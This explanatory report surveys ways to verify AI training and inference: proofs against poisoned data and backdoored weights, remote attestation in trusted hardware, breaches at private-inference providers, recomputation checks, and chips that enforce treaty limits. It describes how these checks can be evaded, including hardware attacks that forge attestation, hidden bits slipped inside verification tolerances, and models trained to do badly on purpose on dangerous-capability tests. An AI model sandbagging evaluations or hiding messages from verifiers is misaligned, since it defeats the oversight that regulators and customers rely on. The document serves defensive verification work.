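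A better option may be to prove that the developer used a training method that limits the influence of poisoned data. For training with differential privacy, Xia and colleagues' VeriDP system proves that the developer capped each example's influence and added the promised noise. A customer would then get the limit on poisoned records' influence without trusting the developer's code. So far VeriDP has handled models with up to 11 million parameters, and it takes up to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. At that rate, proving a single pass through 50,000 examples would take nearly five days. The limit would still be too loose to rule out an attack with 250 documents.

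### Training before and after the proof

A proof of training starts from a set of weights that may already contain a backdoor. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights and assume that a checker can inspect them for hidden information. That is a demanding assumption, since some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who can read every weight. For a model trained from scratch, the developer could use a public method to generate the starting weights from a random number that the auditor helped choose. For a fine-tuned model, the customer also needs a proof for the base model.

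A developer could also hide an undeclared dataset inside the program that performs the training updates and leave the official dataset clean. Liu and Sharma address this by limiting the program's size.

After producing the proof, the developer could continue training in secret and deploy the altered weights. Customers who have the weights can detect this by comparing them with the commitment in the proof. If the model runs on the developer's servers, customers need a proof of inference for each reply, linked to the same commitment. Even a harmless update changes the weights, so the developer must prove that update too to keep the new weights linked to the original training run.

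Secret training matters even more for enforcing a limit on computing. A company could train ten models, choose the best and submit a proof for that run alone. It could also carry out a larger run in another building, where the auditor has no devices on the network. In either case, the proof would be valid but would cover only the declared run. To rule out undeclared runs, a regulator would need to account for all the company's chips, as with proofs of inference.

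## Certificates from trusted hardware and recomputation

Cryptographic proofs take a lot of computation because they can be checked without trusting the provider's computers or seeing the model's weights. Evidence takes much less computation if the user is willing to trust a chip maker, or if the provider is willing to give a verifier the weights.

Chip makers offer trusted execution environments, which are parts of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts their memory, so even the server's administrators shouldn't be able to read it. A provider can run a model in one to offer private inference, in which users send encrypted prompts that only the software inside can decrypt.

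### How remote attestation works

The user still has to know which software is inside, since a dishonest provider could install a program that copies every prompt. An app on the user's device can find out through remote attestation:

1. As the protected machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
2. The software inside creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key in protected memory.
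3. The app sends a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public key.
5. The app checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the measurement with the value published for the software.
6. If everything matches, the app encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it.

A company can use the same steps to protect its model by releasing the key to its encrypted weights only to a machine with the right measurement.

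The machine calculates the measurement by hashing each piece of software together with the previous result:

```
M₁ = hash(0,  start-up code)
M₂ = hash(M₁, operating system)
M₃ = hash(M₂, model server)
```

Changing any of the three programs, or loading them in a different order, changes M₃. If the model server refuses to load weights whose hash is not written into its code, M₃ also identifies the model.

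Leaving out one of the app's checks can undo the protection that trusted hardware provides. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a system that Meta built to run AI on WhatsApp messages. Before the audit, the system's attestation reports contained no timestamp or random number from the app, so the app couldn't tell a new report from an old one. The app could also have accepted a server with outdated AMD firmware, even though researchers had published ways to extract its encryption keys. The app now requires a minimum patch level, which AMD signs. Trail of Bits also found that the system didn't verify the attestation of its Nvidia graphics processors.

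The provider's administrators and the server's main operating system are outside the trusted computing base. The user still has to trust:

- the processor and graphics chips, their firmware and their makers' signing keys;
- all the software inside the protected environment;
- the app that checks the report, and whoever confirms that the published measurement matches the source code;
- everyone who can physically reach the machine.

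In return, the model runs at nearly full speed. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor in 2025, whereas FlashProve multiplies the computation by 70 or more. Losses could be higher for the largest models, which need many processors that constantly exchange data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that Nvidia's protection didn't yet cover jobs spread across several graphics processors, though the company had suggested that its next generation would.

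### Why companies want private inference

In November 2026, the security company Dragos showed that a provider's promise can do little to protect users' data. Since July, its researchers had sent AI providers about two million prompts containing unique web links and login details, and watched for anyone who used those links or details. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had been stealing data from three providers for months without any of the providers noticing. Some of the stolen prompts had a zero-data-retention setting, which is supposed to prevent the provider from ever storing them.

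Some companies also seem to have ignored the setting themselves. One Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened the secret links in about two thirds of the prompts sent with an instruction not to collect or keep data.

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the routing service OpenRouter says it removed three providers and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses it sends requests to). It is now adapting the researchers' method to keep testing providers. Such tests can detect a thief who uses a planted password, but not one who only reads the data.

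Private inference lets users check technical evidence of the provider's policy. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, examines how to build it and covers protecting the model's weights as well as users' data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. Smaller companies already sell it, including Phala and NEAR AI, which both had security incidents that month.

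### Phala and the development mode

Phala runs only private inference, yet it was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Miller writes that the breached server was in a developer bypass mode and the attacker also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected environment. He concludes that the environment should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

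*Is private inference real yet?*, an online registry that tests providers' attestations every day, had publicly warned in May 2026 that Phala's models on one service started from a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in to the protected machine. The registry said that switching to the normal version would fix this, but that no check by the user's software could.

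The login problem may not be the one the attacker used six months later. But this unsafe configuration was visible in the start-up files that the attestation covered, and customers still kept sending prompts. OpenRouter alone sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that on 1 June an attacker used a bug in the software that manages Phala's protected machines to change other customers' machines. Phala undid the changes and fixed the bug. Changing the measured software would alter the measurement, but this helps only if a user's app compares the measurement with the expected value and refuses to connect when they differ.

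### NEAR AI and the flaw in attested code

An attacker breached NEAR AI through software running inside the protected environment, which was switched on at the time. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models. The flaw let the attacker run code on one server and, on 8 November, potentially read the requests it was processing, including those in confidential mode.

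From that server, the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that weren't running in a protected environment. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored conversations from its chat service.

The company explains that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside. The measurement would have matched the published code throughout, because the flaw was in that code.

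Publishing the code did give outsiders a chance to find the vulnerability. Miller describes how teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases. In August it noticed that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September it noticed that only one other program kept outside requests from reaching those functions. But it missed a bug in that program and a control function that could run an attacker's code, and the attacker used both.

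A similar oversight affected Venice, which resells private inference. The key for encrypting the model's answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrote it on every request. An insider could therefore have substituted another key and read the answers, even if every measurement was correct. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed this since March.

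These cases support the view that attestation identifies code without showing that the code is safe. In May, the registry had rated NEAR AI above Phala, partly because NEAR AI published every change to its configuration. That was a good reason to trust NEAR AI more, but the rating didn't measure whether SGLang had bugs. Phala's attestation, by contrast, did reveal a problem, and the main failure was that nobody acted on it.

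Attestation would be more useful with software that engineers have proved correct. A proof like the one for PocketFlow applies to a particular program, and attestation can show that a remote server is running that program. But model servers are much larger than PocketFlow, and Miller knows of only one professional audit, and no proof, of the software that NEAR AI and Phala use to run their protected machines.

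### Attackers who can reach the machine

Someone with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the hardware. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on the memory protection in current cloud servers. The processor encrypts memory but cannot verify that it holds the most recent version of the data. An attacker who controls the server's software and can briefly open the machine can insert a small circuit board that makes the processor accept old data as current. The board costs less than $200 to build.

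On an up-to-date Intel system in its default mode, the researchers used this to read a protected machine's memory. They could also overwrite the measurement a machine reports, so a machine controlled by an attacker could pass as trusted. This is worse than a leak from one server because users would keep sending prompts to the attacker's machine even after checking its report.

Such an attack would be hard for burglars and remote hackers but easy for the provider, the adversary that private inference is meant to exclude. A customer might reasonably trust a large cloud company not to tamper with its own servers, but the attestation report doesn't necessarily show whose building the machine is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement from Google for the main Intel and AMD systems. Phala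 has been working with Intel and others on a separate scheme, Proof-of-Cloud, to verify where a machine is.

### Repeating a sample of the work

In recomputation, the provider records each prompt, reply and random seed, and a verifier with the same weights reruns a random sample of these exchanges on its own computers, so the check doesn't depend on the provider's hardware. Checking is faster than generating because the verifier already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together, whereas the provider had to produce them one at a time.

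As in proof-of-learning, the verifier has to allow for rounding differences. If two possible tokens are almost tied, with scores of 4.1002 and 4.1001 on the provider's chips, the verifier's chips may rank the other one higher even though nobody has cheated. The verifier therefore continues from the provider's token, so that one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

TOPLOC, which Prime Intellect introduced in 2025, compares activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. The provider saves only the largest activations from the last layer, compressed to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In Prime Intellect's tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and never flagged an honest provider.

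DiFR, also from 2025, can check a provider's output using only the tokens. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. When they differ, the provider's token should have been almost tied with the verifier's. DiFR measures how far each of the provider's tokens was from being the verifier's choice.

In tests, DiFR distinguished a model from a cheaper copy with weights rounded to 4 bits. Given 300 tokens from each, it ranked the copy as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. A version that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens.

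In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured how much tolerance is needed for rounding. They ran models on three-token sequences and added up the differences between the scores for every possible next token.

| What changed | Total difference in scores |
|---|---|
| Only the number of requests processed together | At most 10.9 |
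| One step of fine-tuning | At least 471 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | At least 3,499 |
| Another model from the same family | At least 329,096 |

*Results from Pal and colleagues for Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters.*

They recommend accepting differences of up to 15 or 20, which leaves a wide gap between the differences caused by rounding in an honest run and those caused by even a small change to the weights. Rounding might differ in larger models, so a verifier would need to repeat these measurements for each model.

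Pal and colleagues also propose a way for users to check a provider without rerunning the real prompt. The user hides three test tokens among the prompt's tokens and encrypts everything with a method that lets the provider run the model on data it can't read. The results for the test tokens must match a list that a trusted party prepared in advance. A provider who skips one random token of a 103-token input has a 100/103 (about 97%) chance of passing, but saves hardly any computing. Because the prompt is encrypted, the provider can't choose to skip an important word such as "not".

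All these error rates come from tests of particular ways of cheating, and no theorem covers a new method designed to stay within the tolerance. Even a narrow tolerance leaves room for hidden messages. If the verifier accepts either of two tokens at one position in 100, the provider can send one bit with each such choice. A reply of 1,000 tokens could carry 10 hidden bits, or about 0.03% of its size at four bytes per token. A customer who only wants the right model can ignore this leak, but it matters to a government that wants to stop data from leaving a building.

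Anyone can check a public model this way, but a company with a secret model would have to trust an auditor not to leak it. If both sides trust the hardware, the auditor could run the check in a trusted execution environment that reports only the result.

### Chips that enforce rules

Rival governments might not trust each other's auditors, or chips that either side could open in private. Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would add two parts to AI chips. A guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could inspect the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the chip, the guarantee processor and all their memory.

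If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Putting the memory inside would block attacks that use a $200 circuit board, provided the enclosure can withstand tampering by a government's engineers. The design would be open source so that every country could inspect it.

The simplest use is to limit the amount of computation in a training run. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations, and three groups of chips perform 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24. Their guarantee processors exchange signed totals, add them to get 9 × 10^24, and issue a signed statement that the run stayed below the limit. The statement doesn't have to reveal the exact total or anything about the model. If the owners have agreed to enforcement, the processors could also stop the chips when the total reaches the limit.

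A stricter rule could require tests during training. The processors would run an agreed evaluation at intervals and stop training if the model scored too high on a dangerous ability. This would guarantee that the test takes place, but not that the score is meaningful, because a developer could train the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Hardware might be able to show that no such training took place, but this is hard to do while keeping the training method private.

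Someone also has to control the rules. The design allows anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states to set them. The processor could, for example, block the chip unless it installs an update every three months. This would keep old security flaws from lasting for years, but whoever signs the updates would have power over every chip that needs them.

The 2025 report, which ARIA commissioned, describes a proposed device. Confidential computing, which chip makers already sell, provides the encryption and some of the attestation, but the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the secure supply chain still needed development. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. The system couldn't control chips that lack it, so they see it as a way to govern only the most advanced AI.

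### What states should verify first

A treaty to pause or limit AI training would give each country a reason to cheat and to suspect the others. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two things that governments could verify. The first is that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models, which would support a complete pause on training. The second is that training stays within agreed limits, which would let some of it continue.

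*AI 2040*, a published plan for such agreements, recommends verifying inference first and training later. The main argument for this order is that inference is easier to check. A verifier can recompute a sample of replies with methods much like those customers could use, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design for checking large training runs still depends on solving open problems.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates, more optimistically, that measures allowing inference but blocking training might take around a year to put in place. One such measure is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained model disappears before anyone can copy all of it to the servers that would run it. Another is to recompute outputs strictly enough to keep the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%.

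The limit on hidden messages matters because modern training uses a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. A data centre could produce these attempts while appearing to serve customers, then smuggle them to a secret site that does the training. If the data centre sends out a terabyte a day, a limit of 0.01% would leave at most 100 megabytes a day for smuggling. The 0.03% tolerance in the earlier example would be too loose to meet this limit.

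Wiping memory is also difficult. In an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might solve much of this, but wiping would have to become far faster to take only a few minutes.

Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she doesn't consider it useless or want to go straight to verifying training. One reason to work on verifying both is that some governments may not accept a ban on all training, since it would also stop them from training models for medicine or repairing a flaw in an existing model. Limits on training would be less restrictive. Developers might also find training methods that get round the restrictions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow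 AI training?* guesses that this would take at least a year, provided AI doesn't greatly speed up the research.

For now, neither kind of verification is ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on. Checks on inference look like the quickest way to restart existing services, but governments that want to resume any training under an agreement will also need the harder checks, which will take longer to develop.
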